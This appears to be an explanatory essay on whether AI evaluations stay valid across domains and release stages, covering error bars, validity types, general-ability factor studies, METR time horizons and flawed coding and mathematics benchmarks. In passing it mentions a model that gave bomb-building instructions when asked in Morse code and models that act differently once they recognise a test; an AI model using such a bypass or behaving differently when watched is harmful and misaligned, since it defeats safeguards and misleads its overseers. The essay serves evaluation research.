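# Whether AI evaluation reliability varies by domain and release stage

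## What makes an evaluation reliable or valid

An AI evaluation tests an AI system to support a claim about how the system performs outside the test. An evaluator gives a language model (a program that learns from very large collections of text to write, answer questions and operate software) exam questions, coding tasks or simulated situations, scores what it does, and draws a conclusion about what it will do for its users. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Companies rely on the results to decide what to release, and customers rely on them to decide what to buy. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are also among the indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society at large. All these decisions assume that the test results apply outside the test, which may be true in one field but not another, or for one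 version of a system but not the next.

Evaluators nearly always judge a model's safety from its outputs alone. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is because researchers do not yet understand the internal workings of models well enough to base a rigorous safety judgement on them.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do at its best. Success is fairly conclusive, at least for the tasks tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system may have an ability without showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the distinction between competence and performance. Because of this gap, evaluators spend much of their effort on elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best results. *Automated Evaluation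 of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It warns that weak elicitation understates what a model can do, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test also distorts the estimate.

A behaviour evaluation, or propensity evaluation, tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. It supports claims about frequency, such as how often the model will deceive a user or take a risk nobody asked it to take. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured tendencies such as risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (a readiness to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge), and found that they produced predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. A capability score would have missed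 those differences. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for behaviour evaluations, since a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

Safeguard tests examine the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The tester tries to refute the claim that an attacker with a certain amount of skill and time will not get through. How well the test supports that claim depends on which attacks someone thought to try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. It concludes that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

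*Safe for Whom?* (2025) classifies attempts to break through a model's refusals as capability evaluation, while the International Network treats the two separately. The distinction is useful because a model may have the knowledge to do something dangerous, almost never do it unprompted, and still have filters that a patient user can defeat. It also prevents the common mistake of reading refusals as a lack of knowledge. If a model refuses half the questions in a test of its biological knowledge, the low score reflects its safeguards and leaves its knowledge largely unmeasured.

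### Reliability, and what a margin of error covers

Reliability, in the strict sense, is how consistent a test's results are when someone repeats it. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular claim drawn from the result. People conflate the two in everyday speech, and research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) uses "reliability" in another sense. *NIST benchmark reliability* (2026), a comment by Princeton researchers on draft US guidance, uses it to mean the consistency of the agent. This is a different problem from the consistency of the test, although an inconsistent agent will make the test's results less consistent too.

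Suppose a software company is considering an AI agent that fixes bugs. The company tests the agent on 200 bugs from public code repositories, and the agent fixes 140, or 70%. The company would like to conclude that the agent will fix about 70% of the bugs its own customers report.

How precise is the 70%? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the standard error of the score is

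√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which comes to about 6 percentage points. The company can report 70%, plus or minus 6.

This interval is based on Miller's assumption that the tasks in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and it gives a plausible range for the agent's average score over that population. The observed score can differ from that average because of which tasks were drawn and because the agent may perform differently when it repeats a task. Running every task several times and averaging reduces only the second source of error. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and further answers can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. If an agent passed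 and failed exactly the same tasks on every run, the company's test would be perfectly repeatable but would still have a margin of 6 points.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the particular questions in a benchmark) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) shows that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. It also shows that a single average can hide differences in consistency. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, their performance on the table problems was more consistent across repeated attempts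 at the same question but varied more from question to question.

The company's margin is also correct only if the 200 tasks are independent. If they came from 20 repositories, ten from each, an agent that can fix one bug in a repository can probably fix the others. In the extreme case, where the agent either passes all ten or fails all ten, the company effectively has 20 observations and a margin of about 20 points. Real tests can come close to this extreme. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

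A rival agent that scored 74% on the same 200 tasks would lead by four points, but the margin of error on that difference would be nearly 9 points if the company treated the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the agents task by task would narrow the margin to about 6 points if their results correlate at 0.5, so the lead could still be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not statistically significant.

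The interval applies only to tasks like the public bug fixes, which may not resemble the company's own bugs. The public repositories may be small and well documented, while the company's code may be fifteen years old and barely documented. In that case, testing on more public tasks will not help. With 20,000 of them, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.6 points, but the estimate might still be far from the agent's success rate on the company's code.

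### Kinds of validity

AI evaluation researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary from psychologists and educational researchers, who have worked on this problem for decades. Content validity means that the tasks cover what the claim covers. If each of the 200 fixes changes a single file, but a third of the company's bugs involve several files, the test leaves out that third.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test's scores go together with a trusted measure outside the test, called the criterion. Here, the criterion is the share of customer bug reports for which the agent produces a repair that the company's engineers accept. If the company collects scores and outcomes at the same time, it learns about concurrent validity. If it scores the agent in January and counts accepted repairs until the end of March, it learns about predictive validity, which is how well a test result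 predicts a later outcome. Anyone who must decide before release needs predictive validity, since the outcomes do not exist yet. Predictive validity is hard to establish because one agent with one score and one outcome cannot show whether higher scores go with better repairs. The company would need several agents or versions, with scores far enough apart for a relationship to show.

Internal validity concerns what explains the score. Civitaas Insights' blog post *Measuring What Matters* defines it as a test's ability to support a causal conclusion free of confounding factors. It gives contamination, where the model saw test examples during training, as a common threat. The bug fixes in the example are public, so the agent may have seen the answers, in which case its 70% score would partly measure memory.

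External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other settings. In the test, each bug comes with a clear description and an automatic check that the repair works. In practice, customers write vague reports, engineers change their minds halfway, and often no such check exists. An agent can score 70% without cheating, on tasks that cover the right range of bugs, and still do much worse under those conditions. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of their model evaluations.

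Construct validity matters when a claim is about something nobody can observe directly, such as "engineering skill" or "reasoning". A test has construct validity if it measures that quality and little else. The company in the example can largely avoid this issue because it can count accepted repairs.

### Why validity belongs to a claim

The company therefore cannot call its test valid or invalid without saying which conclusion the results are meant to support. The same 140 successes might be good evidence that the agent can fix short, well-described bugs in public code, weak evidence about the company's backlog, and almost no evidence that the agent could replace an engineer. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote of psychological tests in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

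*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases a procedure for AI evaluation on this idea. A claim requires more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. The paper's opening example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions requires little further evidence. Claiming that it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics requires much more, because such reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about either.

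The evaluator first asks whether the claim concerns something directly measurable or an abstract quality, then whether the test measured that thing or something else, and whether the argument depends on an abstract quality. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this procedure to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer such questions, the evaluator must mainly show that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds for other questions and formats. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, the evaluator must also show that GPQA scores predict this ability, and the benchmark's own paper, on which the analysis relies, contains no such evidence. A claim about general reasoning would also require a way to separate reasoning from specialised knowledge and memorisation. A test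 that fails to support the broadest of these claims may still support the narrowest, which is a good reason to keep it.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects the view that validity is a matter of inferences. He holds that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this is too demanding for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He also thinks the inferential view makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of using a score, that the question of what the test measures gets lost. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, a map of how a quality such as reasoning should relate to other qualities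 and to observable performance.

The dispute matters less for claims about outcomes that someone can later count. If scores on the 200 tasks reliably predict accepted repairs, the company can use them without a theory of engineering skill. But Freiesleben's worry still applies, because a company that doesn't know why the scores are predictive has little reason to expect them to stay so for different work or a new model.

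### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark makers address validity. The review started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 articles. The language model GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Each reviewer coded their assigned papers with the same questionnaire, which covered what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

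Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of these papers a reader cannot tell whether a gap such as 70% versus 74% reflects a real difference or chance. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on data chosen because it was easy to obtain.

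The 53.4% figure is based on a lenient standard. Reviewers asked whether each paper assessed its benchmark's validity, and an argument that the design captured users' intentions better could count. The main text also reports that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this appears to include benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves, of which the questionnaire records 119. The appendix gives a more informative figure. It lists 23 papers, about one in twenty, that compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, such as a medical exam score with a model's performance in supporting doctors. The software company would most like to have this kind of evidence.

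The review's percentages are approximate. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, and it stops in 2024, so it cannot show how carefully AI developers validate the tests they run before a release today. However, there is little sign that the problem has gone away. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

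### Four blanks to fill

A claim about an AI system needs a defined scope before anyone can check it. The domain is the field in which the claim is supposed to hold, such as software, medicine or persuasion. It also affects the stakes, since an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations may be unacceptable in a hospital. The task type is the form of the work within a domain. Answering a multiple-choice question about a disease and taking a patient's history over twenty minutes are both medical tasks, but success at one need not imply success at the other. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) recommends that evaluators document this scope, including what falls outside it.

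A system's release stage can be training, internal use, limited release, general release or later updates. One product name can cover a half-trained model, a model without its safeguards and the finished service. A new harness (the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts) can also change the score, even if the model stays the same. A claim therefore has to specify the version as well as the stage. It also needs dates, because users bring new kinds of work and, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, a valid claim may stop being valid as the world changes.

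An evaluation's validity then depends on the specific claim, domain, version and period. For example, the software company could predict that engineers will accept the agent's repairs for between 60% and 80% of customer bug reports about the company's billing software from January to the end of March. This prediction would apply to the version on limited release in January, with its current harness and safeguards. By April the company can count the accepted repairs and check the prediction. If the supplier replaces the model in February, the company will have to count the repairs from each version separately.

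## Whether validity carries over from one domain to another

Suppose the software company's prediction comes true, and its engineers accept 70% of the agent's repairs from January through March. The company now considers buying a second AI system to answer customers' billing complaints. This system also has a high benchmark score. A manager argues that the company can trust the score because benchmark scores were a good guide to bug fixing.

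The argument against the manager starts from the premise that a score supports a claim only when combined with assumptions about tasks, scoring and use. The bug-fixing score was a good guide because the public bugs resembled the company's own, engineers would accept most repairs that passed the automatic checks, and an engineer reviewed each repair before it reached a customer.

The assumptions behind a benchmark score differ by domain. There is no automatic check for whether a reply to an angry customer is good, so the support benchmark may use multiple-choice questions or have another model grade the replies. Nobody at the company will review a reply before the customer reads it, either. Three months of repair data tested the assumptions behind the bug-fixing score but not those behind the support score. Validation in one domain therefore does not establish validity in another.

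The argument shows only that the company has no evidence yet that the support score is a good guide. The score could still be an excellent one. The same reasoning applies within a single domain whenever the tasks, the scoring or the use change. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), who studied tests of common sense, similarly argue in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that anyone who makes a claim beyond the benchmark itself must show that its scores generalise to outside tasks in other contexts and formats, and that the scores add something to what a model's general ability already predicts.

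### The reply from general ability

The manager could reasonably reply that if most differences between models come down to one general ability, a test that measures this ability well is informative about every domain in which the ability helps. The assumptions about tasks and scoring would still differ between bug fixing and billing complaints, but those differences would matter much less.

The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in language models. Across 591 models, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in results. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) starts partly from their study and asks what such a factor measures.

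Whether validity carries over between domains depends on the tests' convergent and discriminant validity. Tests have convergent validity if those meant to measure the same ability have correlated scores. They have discriminant validity if those scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate, but if each correlates just as highly with a geography quiz, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular. In the manager's view, AI benchmarks have strong convergent but weak discriminant validity, which helps anyone who wants to reuse a validation in another domain.

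Factor analysis is the usual way to examine both properties. In its basic form,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores on the various tests, f is its level on a smaller number of unobserved factors, L holds the "loadings" (how strongly each test responds to each factor), and e is error peculiar to each test. The analyst has only the scores, and looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between them. With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.63. Communal (or common) variance is the part of the variation in scores that the factors account for. A factor's share of it is not a share of all the variation, since some of that belongs to the individual tests.

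### A general factor that follows model size

Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, using their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of multiple-choice puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between parts was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while two dissimilar tasks, "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies", correlated at 0.11.

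A conventional five-factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the communal variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 parts. Models with more parameters (the values a model learns in training, and a common measure of its size) tended to score higher on this factor, with an R² of 0.474. Size therefore accounted for nearly half of the variation in the supposed general ability, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size.

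This weakens the manager's reply less than one might expect. If larger models are better at nearly everything, a test that picks out larger models is still informative in many domains. But the company could have learned much of this from the parameter count, and the factor helps less when the candidates are similar in size.

Kearns proposes a different model, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory once the analysis includes size. But his version with the S-shaped curve and no size term divides the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to break up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. All three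 factors also still rise with size, so they have something in common.

He also tested prediction. He hid one part of the benchmark at a time, fitted each method on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 1.473 for an established alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.561. Scores on other puzzles evidently contain useful information that size does not, which supports a moderate version of the manager's reply. However, this evidence comes from one family of multiple-choice puzzles, and none of the 19 parts measures an outcome a customer would care about.

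### Economic benchmarks, and two tests that disagree

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to the company's problem. It uses scores as of 6 July 2026 from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

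Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. The structural test used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than factors from nearly all random datasets of the same shape. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first held 74.5% of the common variance and tracked models' release dates with an R² of 0.505. Zhu used release date in place of model size because developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts secret. Removing the date trend cut the first factor's share to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

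The predictive test hides one economic benchmark and estimates its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. Economic benchmarks are therefore not a separate ability under the structural test, but the predictive test shows that a single index misses some of the variation in their scores. Zhu argues that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test supports the claim.

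The missing information does not appear to be specifically economic, because three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The improvement holds for the linear methods, which fitted the economic scores best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees.

Comparing the two studies shows how much a dominant factor's share depends on the analyst's choices. An S-shaped transformation of the scores broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but a similar transformation raised its share to 91.8% in Zhu's. A large share also does not guarantee predictive power. In Zhu's three-factor solution, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in hidden economic scores, far less than the plain average did.

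The 77% is the best evidence for the manager. If a model's average on other benchmarks predicts its score on simulated professional work this well, a good score in one domain is informative about others. But the typical prediction error was still nearly half a standard deviation, enough to put closely matched models in the wrong order. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so the figure probably overstates how well academic tests alone could predict the scores. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once. Most importantly, the hidden scores are themselves benchmark scores, so all twelve benchmarks could correlate highly and still be poor guides to work outside them.

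### Do tests predict best within their own area?

If validity were specific to domains, a benchmark should best predict performance on tasks in its own domain. A benchmark about social situations, for example, should predict performance on social tasks better than on tasks about physical events. Gevers and Daelemans examined this for common sense, the everyday background knowledge that people leave unstated. They ran 23 open models from six families, released between 2022 and 2024, on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on revised versions of each. They then compared the results with those on eight downstream tasks, which require similar knowledge in richer contexts. These tasks covered social and emotional reasoning, implied meaning in language, and the plausibility of events.

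Across all pairs, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in a matching area than with tasks in other areas. Events and physical plausibility came closest to the expected pattern of stronger correlations within an area, but not consistently. The benchmarks also correlated only weakly with the tasks overall, averaging between 0.25 and 0.38 when the measure was accuracy. Models' ranks, out of 23, differed by about six places between a benchmark and a downstream task.

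One exception was WinoGrande, a benchmark about working out what an ambiguous word refers to, which correlated at 0.88 with a task about people's false beliefs. As a stricter check, Gevers and Daelemans fitted their predictions to five model families and tested them on the sixth. When they added commonsense scores to predictions based on model size and unrelated tests, R² rose from −0.28 (worse than guessing the average) to 0.48 for the false-belief task, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, a task about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. Predictions for sarcasm remained worse than guessing the average.

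Their tentative explanation is that the two successful tasks resemble the benchmarks in form, since both ask the model to choose the option consistent with a described situation. The result for WinoWhat fits this explanation well. WinoWhat paraphrases WinoGrande, yet its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35.

These findings count against both views. The manager should expect decent correlations everywhere, but several were close to zero and some were negative. Someone who thinks validity holds only within a domain should expect higher correlations between tests that share a label such as "social reasoning", but the shared label did not raise them. What the tasks require and how the test presents them may matter more than the name of the field.

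The study is limited evidence, however. One downstream task had only 31 questions, which gives each model's score a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and noise of this size pulls correlations towards zero. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and performance on unrelated tests at once, no correlation remained statistically significant, but with 23 models such an analysis can detect only very strong effects. The models are old, and the downstream tasks are themselves tests, scored by the probability the model assigns to each answer option.

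### Lower ability is not lower validity

The general-factor studies are also limited because they measure differences between models. If every model were far worse at handling complaints than at fixing bugs, the correlation between the two could still be close to 1. The company could identify the best available support system and still end up with one that fails most customers.

In July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from the research organisation METR, compared AI agents' 50% time horizons on existing benchmarks in several fields. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. For the best models at the time, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software. For operating a computer through its visual interface, they were 40 to 100 times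 shorter, although they were growing at a similar rate. These figures are now out of date, but they illustrate the difference between ability and validity. A shorter horizon in one domain means that agents are less able there, but it does not mean that the test is less valid.

The measure loses its validity when the length of a task has little to do with its difficulty. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses, METR assumes that

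log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own software and research tasks β averaged about 0.6, so that doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. If β is close to zero, long tasks are hardly more difficult than short ones and the horizon means very little. METR therefore left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25.

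Task length strongly predicted difficulty on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but hardly at all on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the weak link between video length and accuracy more than the model's ability to handle long videos. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps to the question, and points out that a person can skip through a video. Part of the problem may therefore be that video length is a poor substitute for human working time, for which no data were readily available.

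The contrast with LiveCodeBench is less certain than it looks, because the human times there were rules of thumb (8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems) in which METR has little confidence. Even so, the measure's fit varied within fields. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science benchmark discussed earlier, task length seemed to predict difficulty well for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo and poorly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In software, where time horizons work best, the price of a freelance coding job did not significantly predict whether the model o1 could do it, so a "price horizon" would not have been useful.

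The comparison also assumes that one of its parameters carries over between domains. For some benchmarks, including the one for visual computer use, METR had only overall scores and could not estimate the slope β, so it used the 0.6 from its software and research tasks. On LiveCodeBench, where METR could check this assumption, the true slope was much steeper, and using 0.6 exaggerated the horizon of a strong model. The very short horizons for computer use may be roughly right, but they depend partly on length and difficulty being related there in the same way as in software.

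METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, explains that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR expects horizons to differ greatly between domains, by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even in the domains it tests, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

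### Matching capabilities to tasks

Another approach is to work out which abilities a system has and which ones a job needs, rather than carry over scores. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to high jumping. An athlete's 85% success rate is of little use without the heights of the bars, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height.

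To estimate the capabilities of six AI systems, the researchers had two AI models rate about 19,500 existing test questions for how much each demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, planning and social understanding. They dropped two capabilities, including prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the two raters did not agree reliably on them. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that are demanding in one respect tend to be demanding in others. A statistical model then estimated each system's levels from the questions it got right and wrong. The systems had similar profiles, strong in factual knowledge and language and weak in reasoning about objects. An analysis of differences between models would overlook a weakness that all of them share.

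For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work chose the capabilities that mattered most for their main activities and divided 100 points among them. The suitability score is an average of a system's capability levels, weighted by these points. By default it is a geometric average, which low levels pull down more than they would an ordinary average. Prunty and colleagues stress that the score does not test whether a system meets the minimum that a task requires. For example, if handling complaints depends 80% on language and 20% on planning, a system with a level of 50 in language and 5 in planning scores 50^0.8 × 5^0.2, or about 32. On their scale, a question at the second of five levels of demand has a difficulty of about 7.4. If handling complaints requires planning at that level, the system falls short, but its score of 32 does not show this.

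Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose capabilities they had set themselves. The method recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well from their simulated answers, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the simulation and the analysis used the same assumptions about how capabilities combine, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result does not establish whether those assumptions are true. They leave to future work whether performance on real tasks follows the same pattern. They offer the scores for choosing candidates for a pilot, so the software company could use them to decide which support system to try first. The company would still have to run the pilot and read the replies to find out whether that system handles complaints properly.

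## Software, mathematics and research tasks

Software and mathematics seem to be the easiest fields in which to test an AI system, because a computer can check the answers. An evaluator can run a program through a set of tests after a model tries to fix a bug, or compare the model's solution to a mathematics problem with an answer key. These checks take seconds, need no expert and give the same result every time. *AI in math*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives automatic checking as one reason why few fields test AI reasoning as clearly as mathematics.

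However, passing the check shows that a model can do a programmer's or a mathematician's work only if the answer key is right, the check covers what matters in the job, and the model passed by doing the task. Each of these assumptions has failed in a widely used test.

### Errors in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of bug fixing, contains 500 problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI published this selection in 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to find those with unfair tests.

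The screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

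These flaws lower scores by causing correct work to be rejected. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that models often failed, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the other problems are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so real improvement could raise scores only slightly.

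Contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it.

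The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because unfair tests favour models that memorised the original repair over models that never saw it. A gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect their training data more than their skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

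Many of the flaws again lower scores, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. But some tests check too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models had by then reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those percentage points came from flawed tasks. The models may have passed some of these by correctly guessing an unstated requirement and others with an incomplete repair.

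FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, contained many errors. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

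When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer scores zero, and a model is unlikely to match the key unless it repeats the problem writer's mistake. Errors in the key should therefore lower scores for all models alike. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account, reports this pattern, with scores rising across the board after the correction and the ranking staying much the same. The uncorrected benchmark evidently ranked models fairly well but understated how many problems they could solve.

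### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that models tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find poor repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR (2026) looked for such repairs in a March study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs to three of the benchmark's projects. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

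Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some rejected repairs were only untidy, but others failed to fix the reported bug or broke other code. Results were similar under a more lenient standard, which counted any repair that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

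If the same ratio held for the software company in the earlier example, its engineers would accept about 70 of the agent's 140 successful fixes, and the 70% score would correspond to 35% in practice. The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a fix after the maintainer's comments, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current systems. METR also found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that result disappeared when it excluded GPT-5, the one model that had not led the field at its release.

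METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one bug. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The small sample may explain part of the difference, since one bug in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two groups also applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a working repair, while METR's maintainers asked whether they themselves would accept the repair. A working repair that fails an unfair test can still be too untidy to accept, in which case the maintainers would not count it as wrongly rejected.

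### From answers to proofs

Mathematics has a similar gap between what a benchmark checks and what the job requires. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a whole number or some other concrete expression, so that grading is easy. A model can reach the right answer through a flawed argument, which would not give mathematicians the proof they need.

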